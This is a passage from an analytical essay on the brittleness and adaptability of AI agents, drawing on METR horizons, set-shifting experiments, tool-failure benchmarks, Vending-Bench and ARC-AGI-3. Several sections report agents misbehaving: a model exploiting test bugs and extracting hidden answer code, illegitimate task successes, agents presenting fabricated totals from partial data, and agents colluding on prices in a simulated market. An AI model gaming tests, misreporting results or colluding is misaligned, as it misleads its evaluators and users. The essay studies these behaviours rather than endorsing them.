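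The harness makes that connection, so the agent can look up the bank's new specification, write a converter, test it on one file, and hold back the rest until somebody approves. The same model in a harness without web access or a way to pause might send malformed files until it ran out of steps. A test of the agent therefore measures both the model and the harness, and a poor result may be due to the harness. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* offers some support for this. When the experimenters swapped language models, the stronger ones did better at the tasks but the pattern of resilience scores stayed similar, which they took as a sign that resilience belongs to the whole agent system. All three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so we can infer little from the comparison about far more capable models.

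The widest unit of analysis is the joint cognitive system, which includes the people around the agent. Suppose the agent fails overnight, an alert wakes an engineer, and the engineer phones the bank, which agrees to accept the old format for another week. Every customer receives a correct bill, so the company has shown graceful extensibility even though its agent has not. *Expect the Unexpected* chooses this unit for robots and locates the capacity to handle a robot's failures in the people around it.

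Which system to study depends on the question. A company that wants to know whether its customers will receive their bills should study the joint system. The dispute over whether broad competence lets agents adapt at their limits concerns the model and its harness without human intervention. Evidence about one system does not transfer to the other. For example, a collapse seen when an agent is tested in a laboratory may be harmless where an engineer is on call.

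## Whether broader ability removes the limit or moves it

In the mid-1980s, while cognitive systems engineers were documenting brittle machines, several artificial intelligence researchers thought broader knowledge would make programs less brittle. Programs built for one narrow subject failed as soon as a case fell outside it, so the researchers expected a program with some knowledge of nearly everything to fail much less. Language models come closer to that breadth than any earlier machine. Their record is therefore relevant to the first two premises of the argument, that every system has a finite competence envelope and that events outside it keep occurring.

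### The proposal that breadth cures brittleness

*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) announced a project to build a very large store of everyday knowledge over the following decade. The paper first describes how people cope with the unexpected. When specialists' knowledge doesn't apply, they reluctantly fall back on more general knowledge, which is less powerful. This includes encyclopedic facts and the common sense that encyclopedias take for granted, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. The paper also counts everything a person knows about unrelated subjects, because it can help by analogy. A doctor who is stuck might think of the disease as an enemy and borrow the idea of containing it.

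Lenat and colleagues' main example was a rule in a medical expert system: if the doctor asks whether the patient has a symptom and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has it. The rule looks sensible to us because we know what patients and interviews are, but the program has only labels for them. It therefore cannot work out when the rule fails, and engineers have to add each exception after a wrong diagnosis. They described how their system, Cyc, would derive the exceptions from general facts about communication and memory. For example, the patient might have misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer or not wanted to give it.

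*Common Sense Reasoning*, a later account of the project, also attributed the brittleness of expert systems mainly to a lack of common sense. Its example was a program that has many rules about skin diseases but is useless outside that domain and lacks facts such as that inanimate objects don't get diseases.

John Holland, a computer scientist, put more trust in learning. In a 1986 chapter on escaping brittleness, he proposed general-purpose learning algorithms for systems made of many simple rules. Each rule pairs a condition with an action, and the system checks all the rules at once against a description of the situation. One algorithm strengthens rules that lead to success, and another builds new rules from parts of the strong ones. Bull's *Learning Classifier Systems* quotes a book from the same year in which Holland and his co-authors claimed that these mechanisms let a system perform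 and learn without the brittleness of most expert systems.

Language models fulfil much of what Lenat and colleagues hoped for, by a route they had ruled out. They thought people would have to encode the world's knowledge down to some level of detail, with "no way to finesse this". Training on text got around this, and a current model can list reasons why a patient's "yes" might be misleading, although nobody entered the facts about communication one by one. Language models fulfil less of what Holland hoped for. His rules kept changing while the system worked, whereas a deployed language model's parameters normally stay fixed, so whatever an agent learns during a task has to fit into its context or into notes that the harness keeps.

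Having knowledge is also different from using it. Brachman and Levesque argued in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) that no quantity of commonsense facts amounts to common sense, which they defined as an ability to use everyday knowledge effectively for practical goals. Someone following a routine has to notice that something unusual has happened, recall the relevant experience, and know when to give up and try something else. They also held that systems trained on large amounts of data were as brittle as the old expert systems. Their examples were image classifiers, self-driving cars and early language models, so this judgement is weak evidence about the agents of 2026. The distinction between having and using knowledge still matters, because an agent may have read a great deal about unreliable weather forecasts and not think of it while planning a route.

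Lenat and colleagues also noticed that some analogies fail gently at their limits, while others are a powerful guide in one situation and a fatal trap in a nearly identical one. Their example of a trap was the idea that nuclear weapons are like conventional weapons. General knowledge therefore has its own limits, where a borrowed idea no longer applies. Breadth might greatly enlarge the envelope, but performance could still drop abruptly at its boundary.

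### How far the limit has moved

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Each agent attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

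*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives five of the new estimates.

| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

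The horizon grew about ninetyfold between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. On the new suite, it had doubled every 131 days since 2023. By March 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at almost exactly 12 hours.

The growth is real, but some tenfold increases are harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems, while outside that range difficulty rises much as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so the table makes some of the early progress look more impressive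 than it was and the later progress less impressive.

METR trusts its longest measurements least. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, people have completed only 5 under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the other 26. In *Impact of Modelling Assumptions on Time Horizon Results*, METR (2026) adds that the suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and that a few tasks can change a result considerably. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic, the model's developer, told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

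Cheating made the next measurement less reliable. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of a task more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. METR's estimate of the 50% horizon is 11.3 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, 71 hours if METR discards them, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. The problem may also affect earlier results. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account, METR reviewed the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

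METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report, some abilities were still improving exponentially but models remained weaker at work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The limit has moved a long way, but much further for some kinds of work than for others. One likely reason is that developers can most easily use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

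### The shape of the decline

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell gradually, dropping 30 percentage points as tasks became almost eleven times as long. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes and its 50% horizon was 289 minutes. An agent with a sharp limit on task length would instead complete nearly every task up to that length and fail nearly every longer one.

A simple guess would be that an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this half-life model in 2025, counting minutes by the time a person would need. The reasoning is that a long task is a chain of steps, and an error at any step can ruin the whole. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

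p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The success rate then falls to a half for tasks of length h, a quarter at 2h and an eighth at 3h. The 80% horizon is h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. For Claude Opus 4.5 that gives 93 minutes, more than three times the 27 minutes that METR reported.

METR's own curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal (h/t)^β, where h is the agent's 50% horizon and t is the task length. An agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes that succeeds on 80% of 27-minute tasks has odds of 4 to 1 at that length, so (289/27)^β = 4 and β is about 0.58. Each doubling of task length then divides the odds by 1.5. The table compares the two curves for this agent.

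| Task length | Success on the logistic curve | Success at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 93 minutes | 66% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 39% | 24% |
| 24 hours | 28% | 3% |

An agent on the logistic curve fails more often on short tasks, and less often on very long ones, than an agent with a constant failure rate. METR also tried a survival curve, which lets the failure rate change with task length. If we draw one such curve, a Weibull curve, through the two horizons, the failure rate in the hundredth minute is less than a tenth of the rate in the first. Taken literally, this would mean that an agent becomes far more reliable once it has got through the start of a task.

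Measurement error is another possible explanation. Until 3 March 2026, a mistake in METR's statistics made every curve slightly too shallow, which generally lowered 80% horizons, and the 27-minute figure dates from before the correction. Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. If some tasks labelled as 20 minutes actually take an hour, an agent will appear to fail at short tasks.

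Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve further. METR showed this by changing Claude Opus 4.6's record to count every task under 15 minutes as a success, which made the fitted curve steeper. Although the altered record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

We can estimate how much of the gradual slope these problems explain by comparing the two horizons. The half-life model predicts that the 80% horizon will be about 32% of the 50% horizon. The ratio was 9% for Claude Opus 4.5 and, after METR corrected its mistake, still about 10% for Claude Opus 4.6. It rose to 17% when METR tried to remove the effect of noisy task lengths, and to 19% when it also left out the public tasks. Measurement error may therefore account for a good part of the gap, though METR warns that its noise correction is very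 uncertain. Fithian's result suggests another reason for caution, because if difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, a small change in an agent's success rate could move its 80% horizon by many minutes.

METR tried many ways of fitting its results. The one that best predicted results on tasks outside the fitted data gave every model the same slope and let only the horizon differ. On a logarithmic scale, then, a more capable model has roughly the same curve as a weaker one, shifted towards longer tasks. We would expect this if greater ability moved the limit without changing its shape. It is not proof, because the data may be too noisy to reveal real differences in slope, and the comparison covers only limits on task length.

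### What a smooth average can hide

An agent's success rate can decline gradually across the whole suite even if it drops suddenly in each kind of work. Suppose an agent does five kinds of work equally often, and in each kind it completes every task up to a certain length and none that are longer. If those limits are 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours, 16 hours and 64 hours, the agent completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 60% of two-hour tasks and 40% of eight-hour tasks. Its average success rate falls by only 20 percentage points each time the tasks become four times as long, but a company that uses it for one kind of work would see success drop from 100% to zero at a single task length.

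The half-life model could also explain these results without sharp limits, if it holds within each kind of task. If 40% of tasks have a half-life of 29 minutes and the other 60% have one of about 18 hours, the combined success rate is 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 289 minutes, the same as for Claude Opus 4.5. This mixture would also explain why the agent appears to become more reliable after the opening minutes. Its reliability on each kind of task stays constant, but most of the difficult tasks have already failed, so those that remain are mostly easy.

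METR's results for GPT-5 show how much an agent's success depends on the task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the model's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, six attempts would all succeed on only about one task in 64, and all fail on about one in 64. The agent's chance of success was therefore far from 50% on most tasks near its horizon.

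This is good evidence of uneven ability, but it does not establish brittleness. The tasks differ in many ways, and METR did not take one task and make its conditions gradually stranger. GPT-5 might have failed a particular two-hour task because it lacked a skill it would also have lacked in a ten-minute task.

A task's length is also a poor measure of how many surprises it contains. A clerk could spend a week copying figures from a thousand paper invoices without meeting anything unfamiliar. An engineer might handle the change in the bank's file format in ten minutes, yet it falls outside what the billing agent's instructions cover. Long tasks give surprises more opportunities to occur, and METR tries to make its longest ones more than a series of separate small jobs. Its typical example is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone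 who remembers the earlier attempts. An agent that completes such a task has coped with some things it did not expect. But METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with clear success criteria, which removes many of the surprises of ordinary work. Tests such as ARC-AGI-3, which puts agents into unfamiliar games without instructions, address novelty more directly.

### Why some limit remains

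Woods's argument from finite resources and continuing change is the simplest case for a permanent limit. It applies equally to an agent with a four-minute horizon and to one with a four-century horizon, so we can't use it to determine where the limit lies or what happens there.

John Doyle, a control theorist, and his colleagues offer a more specific reason. They describe complex engineered and biological systems as robust yet fragile, because the mechanisms that protect a system from expected disturbances make it vulnerable to others. Control engineers can prove a version of this for simple feedback systems. Let S(ω) be the factor by which a feedback loop multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω, so that a factor below 1 means that the loop dampens the disturbance. For a broad class of linear systems that are stable without feedback,

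∫₀^∞ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0

The logarithm is negative where the loop dampens disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and the two must cancel. An aircraft controller tuned to suppress slow gusts will therefore amplify some faster ones. The theorem does not cover language-model agents, which are not linear feedback loops. Larger models and more training have often improved performance on many kinds of task at once, so agents do not seem to face such a strict trade-off. The idea of "robust yet fragile" systems is still a reason to look for new weaknesses in agents, but it does not prove that they exist.

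In 2016, Woods drew a warning from Doyle's work and named it Doyle's Catch. Engineers with modern tools for simulation and prototyping can make almost anything work in a demonstration if they simplify the conditions enough. A system needs much more robustness to work in the real world, and the mechanisms that provide it add complexity, which creates new ways to fail. Engineers can therefore learn little from a successful demonstration about how much work remains.

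METR's tasks are much more demanding than a staged demonstration but share some of its simplicity. METR describes them as much cleaner than real work and found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In follow-up research, performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

Naam's November 2026 commentary, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that agents there manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark horizons suggest. He reports that the horizon at an 80% success rate on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. These data are closer to ordinary use than any benchmark, but the set of tasks was not fixed, so if OpenAI's staff gave better agents messier work, the measured horizon would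 lag behind the agents' ability.

Woods's law of stretched systems holds that organisations use any improvement to do more, or to do it faster, until the system is again working close to its capacity. In *The Laws of Fluency and Stretched Systems*, he adds that the adaptations that keep a system functioning can contribute to later brittleness if nobody manages them. In his 2015 slides, *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, he writes that designers promise automation will free people's time, but in practice it creates new kinds of mental work, often at the wrong moments, and gives people more activities to track. He dates the recurring hope that "a little more technology will be enough, this time" to 1984.

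The logistic curve shows what stretching would do to an agent's failure rate. Suppose a company's agent completes 80% of its 27-minute tasks, and then a new model arrives with the same slope and a horizon four times as long. If the company leaves the work unchanged, the agent will complete 90% of the tasks, which halves the number of failures. If the company assigns tasks that are also four times as long, the agent will fail as often as before, and each failure will spoil 108 minutes' worth of work instead of 27.

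The law therefore gives a cause for the second premise but not for the first. Events outside the envelope keep coming partly because people keep moving the work towards its edge. But the law is a generalisation about organisations, which can act otherwise. A company can keep a new agent on the old duties, and a regulator can require it to. The law also gives no rate, so we cannot infer from it whether harder assignments will use up all of an agent's improvement or only a tenth of it.

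### Limits beyond the work assigned

A real limit may have no practical importance. Brachman and Levesque concede that brittleness may not be a critical problem for a program that only plays chess, whose entire world is a board and its pieces. A pocket calculator cannot handle a thousand-digit number, but a shopkeeper doesn't need it to. The argument's first premise can therefore be true of a system while the second is false of the job it does. A limit's importance depends on how often the work reaches it, and a much more capable agent could have an envelope that contains everything its owner will ever ask of it.

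This reply is strongest for closed and stable work, which is less common than job descriptions suggest. An agent with a fixed duty can face new conditions even if its owner never asks more of it. At the billing company, the agent has to cope with a new file format whenever a bank changes its own. Tax rules also change, customers find new ways to fill in forms, and criminals deliberately look for cases that the agent handles badly.

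Greater breadth can still make cases beyond an agent's limit rare. Suppose one billing run in 50 goes beyond what an old agent can handle, compared with one in 5,000 for its replacement. A company that does one run a night would see the old agent reach its limit about every seven weeks and the new one about once in 14 years. By then it would probably have replaced the agent several times, and it could reasonably ignore the limit unless a single undetected failure would be very costly. By contrast, at a payments firm that does 500 runs a day, the old agent reached its limit ten times a day, which gave staff constant practice in dealing with the consequences. The new agent reaches its limit once every ten days.

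## Whether agents change their approach when the situation changes

A payments firm whose agent reaches its limit once every ten days still needs to know what the agent will do when it does. According to the third premise, the agent will neither adapt nor recognise that it has reached its limit. To test whether agents adapt, experimenters have changed agents' tools during a task and put agents into games without explaining the rules.

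### What a fair test needs

Suppose a bank changes its file format and the billing agent's run fails that night. We can't learn much from this failure alone, because the agent might have failed anyway. A fair test needs a control in which the same agent, with the same history, continues without the change. The tester can't tell the agent about the change, since an agent that follows an instruction to use the new format hasn't adapted to anything, but the results of the agent's actions must contain some sign of it. Some approach must also still work after the change, because if the bank has stopped accepting files altogether, a flexible agent and a rigid one will both fail.

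Psychologists have long used tests of this kind on people. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and learns only whether each choice was right. Once the person has found the rule, the experimenter changes it without warning. Some people switch after a few errors, while others keep sorting by the old rule. Psychologists call the ability to switch rules "set-shifting".

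### A set-shifting test for agents

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, built a version for language-model agents. In the main experiment, an agent receives up to 90 requests in one long session, each to find a meeting time and draft a message proposing it. The agent has three groups of five tools for looking up free times. All fifteen take the same inputs and do the same job, and their names and descriptions don't indicate which to prefer. At any moment, the tools in one group work, while those in the other two return only a failure message.

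Group A worked for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. Ye then saved the session and continued it in three ways: B kept working (the control), A started working again, or C worked for the first time. After 25 more requests, the two branches with a change each split into three again. The agent could see the full history of its session throughout, so it always had the evidence of what had worked.

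Ye ran four models 16 times each in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness. A request counts as complete if the agent used at least one working lookup tool, gathered the other information it needed, and took no action the user hadn't asked for, such as sending the message. The table gives the percentage of requests each model completed in each of four stretches of 25.

| Model | B still works | A works again | C works for the first time | C still works, next 25 requests |
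|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 | 68 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 | 49 |

Every model completed fewer requests when C took over than in the control. The completion rate was 11 percentage points lower for GPT-5.5, 28 for DeepSeek, 40 for MiMo and 41 for Gemini. Another 25 requests with C still working raised completion by at most 10 points, so agents that had missed the change mostly kept missing it. Going back to A was easier, and completion rates for GPT-5.5 and MiMo barely fell.

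Most of the agents settled into routines. Ye counted a routine whenever an agent called the same set of groups for every request in a stretch that involved a lookup. Gemini and MiMo did this in 66% of stretches, DeepSeek in 50% and GPT-5.5 in only 9%. Routines formed within a few requests of a change and rarely shifted afterwards. DeepSeek tended to choose one group early in the session and keep it, so it did very well or very badly depending on whether that group was the right one.

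In one session, DeepSeek chose tool group A at the start and kept it through both changes. On the 41st request, for a Tuesday morning meeting, two group A tools failed. The model wrote only "All failed" in its reasoning, then took an afternoon time from a time-zone tool and drafted the message. It handled the next 24 requests the same way, with different names and dates.

This looks like what Woods calls getting stuck in outdated approaches, but some of the failures had another cause. DeepSeek had settled on B in 12 of its 16 sessions before C took over, and whenever it missed C in those sessions, it went back to B. MiMo had settled on B in only 2 of 16. It had trouble learning which group worked in the first place, so it had no clear habit to abandon.

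### Trying everything

Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in only six runs, completed 99% of requests after the change to C. Among the four main models, the higher a model scored on a general index of ability, the less performance it lost. The rival view predicts this pattern, but four models is a small sample.

The stronger models coped with the change to C while still sending most of their lookup calls to the other groups. GPT-5.5 called all three groups on about half of the requests, and only 25% of its lookup calls went to C. For Opus 4.8 the figure was 34%, about what an agent would get by calling each group equally often. An agent that always tries every group will complete the request whichever one works, so it doesn't have to notice the change. This redundancy is sensible when a lookup uses few resources, but it would be a poor policy for tools that place an order or charge a fee with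 each call. Opus 4.8 could also commit to one group, sending 97% of its calls to A when A came back.

Ye's main score, set-shifting accuracy, penalises this kind of caution. It is the product

Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

where s_k is the share of lookup calls that went to the working group after the k-th change. An agent that divides its calls equally among three groups scores 1/3 after one change and 1/9 after two, even if it completes every request. The completion rates are therefore a better guide to whether an agent coped, while Φ indicates how decisively it switched.

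Ye then added an instruction to keep using whichever tool had last succeeded and to change groups as soon as it failed. GPT-5.5's average Φ rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74, and after the change to C neither model left C out of a request again. MiMo and Gemini hardly improved. The two stronger models could therefore switch decisively but normally didn't, which fits Brachman and Levesque's distinction between having knowledge and using it. However, Ye knew what kind of change was coming when writing the instruction. A company could write a similar one after its first such failure, but not for a change that nobody has imagined.

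Ye reran one sequence of changes, replacing the bare failure message with a notice that the tool was temporarily unavailable. Φ stayed almost the same for both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek, though these reruns had only five and four sessions. In a second harness, again with four sessions per model, each of the three models tested behaved much as before, so the first harness probably did not cause this behavior.

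### When tools fail

Tool failures pose a similar problem on a shorter timescale. *Bench2Robust* (2026) distinguishes three correct responses: retry the call, switch to an alternative, or stop and pass the problem on when no alternative remains. The agent has to work out which one suits the failure.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 400 tasks, first undisturbed and then with tool failures at chosen points. Some failures produced an error message, while others returned wrong data in the right format, such as a negative stock count. Either kind could be temporary or permanent. With a prompt that warned of failures and outlined what to do, agents recovered from 81% of temporary failures that produced an error message, where a second attempt is enough, and from 38% of permanent ones. When the tool returned wrong data, they recovered from about 28% of temporary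 failures and 18% of permanent ones.

Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 77% on undisturbed tasks to an average of 22% across the four kinds of failure. GPT-5.5's fell from 70% to 31%, and Qwen3.5-397B's from 42% to 17%. Claude thus kept 28% of its original success rate, GPT-5.5 45% and Qwen 40%, so a higher success rate on undisturbed tasks did not reliably mean a smaller proportional fall. This is evidence against the rival view, which Ye's completion rates support.

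Zhu and colleagues also compared six open-weight models. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 percentage points in ordinary success but only 5 in recovery. The exact ratio is not very reliable, because the models came from several developers and differed in many ways besides size. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) gives a cleaner comparison of two models with the same architecture, DeepSeek V3 and V3.1. V3 scored 59% on a set of office-style computing tasks and V3.1 scored 92%. Roig attributes the improvement mainly to reinforcement learning after the initial training.

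Roig also read 900 records of three 2025 models working on files, spreadsheets and databases. The tasks had no hidden change and no control, so the records can't measure adaptation, but they do contain examples of it. IBM's Granite 4 Small often guessed the name of a database table and got an error. In successful runs it then listed the real tables, looked up their columns and rewrote the query. In other runs it kept guessing column names or dropped part of the question, for example by counting orders from every region when the task specified one. In one run it left out a closing bracket in a command and failed 19 times to correct it, despite an error message that mentioned the format. Telling it to start by looking up the database's structure raised its success on one database task from 13 of 30 runs to all 30.

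Agents cannot respond to a failure they don't notice. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately introduced faults into 2,100 runs, each on a task designed to have a workaround. Agents answered correctly in 19% of runs with the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 68% with the best, DeepSeek-V4. Faults most often led to false answers when a tool returned incomplete data without an error. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the true figure was $48,750. In 91% of runs where a tool returned incomplete or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once.

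Such an agent registered no sign that its plan was failing, so it didn't knowingly persist with a failing plan. Better signals can help. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that a monitor raised success on Zhu and colleagues' tasks from 11% to 28% across four models by attaching a note to each suspect result, naming what was wrong and which tools might help. However, the monitor detected these problems for the agents.

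### A simulated year in business

A short task may not give an agent enough time to find a better approach. Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, has an agent run a simulated vending business for a year. The second version adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The score is the agent's year-end bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, but the best models earn only a small fraction of that.

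The poor earnings are weak evidence that the agents are rigid. There is no matching year without the disruptions to compare against, so a low balance could equally reflect weak bargaining or bad pricing from the first day. The $63,000 is also an estimate of what a good strategy would earn, and nobody has measured what people earn doing the same job.

In a newer competitive version, several agents run rival machines and can email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that agents began to coordinate prices when they learned that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The agents clearly responded to their competitors, but the balance doesn't measure how much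 those responses earned. It also can't be compared with the $63,000, which came from a business without rivals of this kind.

### Games without instructions

The best evidence that agents can adapt comes from ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo command and selecting a cell. The agent is told to win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. It has to explore, build a model of the game, infer the goal and plan a route to it. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones, and the designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols so that general knowledge would help as little as possible.

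The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only those that at least two of them finished on first encounter. When it reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one, not that every person did. The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. If the baseline is h actions and the agent takes a, it scores

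S = min(1.15, h/a)²

for that level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores nothing, and later levels count for more.

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same provider-neutral "Standard" harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The score depends on both how many levels an agent completes and how many actions it uses, so it is not the share of games won. An agent could score 62.7% by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by completing fewer levels more efficiently. The second is closer to what ARC Prize has seen, since frontier models tend either to work out a game and play it about as efficiently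 as people do, or not to work it out.

In a separate experiment, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it began with a route-finding program. It later added the rules of combat, then a model of the guards' patrols, and it wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. This result comes closest of all these to Woods's idea of a new regime of performance, because Astra built resources it lacked at the start and revised its model when the game made that necessary.

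These results refute the third premise's first claim in its general form, because at least one machine can adapt to situations it has not met before, sometimes more efficiently than most people. However, training on similar games may explain some of this success. ARC Prize believes that developers' models had learned a great deal, by accident or design, from material resembling its two earlier benchmarks, and a developer could generate millions of practice games in the style of the third. The games used for scoring are private and deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes memorised solutions unlikely but doesn't exclude general practice at puzzle games. ARC Prize treats the result as progress towards generalisation, but notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

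The ARC-AGI-3 results are compatible with Ye's. An agent in ARC-AGI-3 begins with no routine for the game, and the need to explore is obvious from the first screen. In Ye's sessions, the work looked familiar, and the agent had spent 40 requests building habits that the next change made useless, so the two tests may involve different abilities. The models also differ. GPT-5.5, the strongest of Ye's four main models, scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. Ye tested neither Astra nor Opus 5, so the habits seen in mid-2026 may already be less common. Running Astra through the same sessions would test this directly.

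### Memory and the gap between harnesses

Astra scored 99.9% on the same private games in a second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter. In the Standard harness, an agent carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one action to the next and condenses the history when it grows too long. With the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

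OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move from a record of moves and brief notes. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

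The adapter contains no game solutions, so the 37-point gap between Astra's two scores doesn't come from human help in the ordinary sense. Astra works things out in both harnesses, but it loses much of what it has worked out in the Standard harness. Thinking more at each move is a poor substitute for retaining it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum effort in the Standard harness.

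Other harnesses do contain human insight. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of another game, but the score stayed at 0% in yet another. The foundation concluded that specially engineered harnesses don't carry over reliably to unseen games. Strands Agents, which makes an agent harness, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the official test. That claim would need independent checking before we could tell how much of the gain came from memory and how much from strategy.

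The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model, so the rise from 0.50% to Astra's 62.7% is a fair measure of progress between models. A company that deploys an agent will use whatever memory it can get, so Astra's 99.9% is the better estimate of what the model and harness can do together. Some news reports compared that 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness, which combines the difference between the models with the difference between the harnesses.

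Memory can't fully explain why Ye's agents missed the change, because they kept their complete history. They had the evidence but did not act on it.

### What remains when the task ends

Suppose the billing agent discovers the bank's new file format one night and writes a converter. Its parameters haven't changed; what it learned is in its context, which the harness normally clears when the run ends. The next night's run may start by expecting the old format again, and the agent could rediscover the new one every night without getting any faster at it.

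A harness can avoid this by letting the agent save notes or programs to files and read them at the start of the next run. The converter would then still be available on the second night. But a note that was correct in March may be outdated by June. If the bank changes its format again, the agent has to question the instructions it wrote, which is set-shifting over months instead of minutes. Sustained adaptability would require the agent to revise old notes as well as add new ones. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this, since an agent's notes need to stay accurate for only one game.

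Developers can make a lesson permanent by training the model further or releasing a new one, as DeepSeek did between V3 and V3.1. This can reach every user at once, but the developer chooses which failures to fix and may never address one involving a format used by a single regional bank. Fixes also take time, and agents already in use do not benefit until their model is replaced.

### Limits of competence and limits of permission

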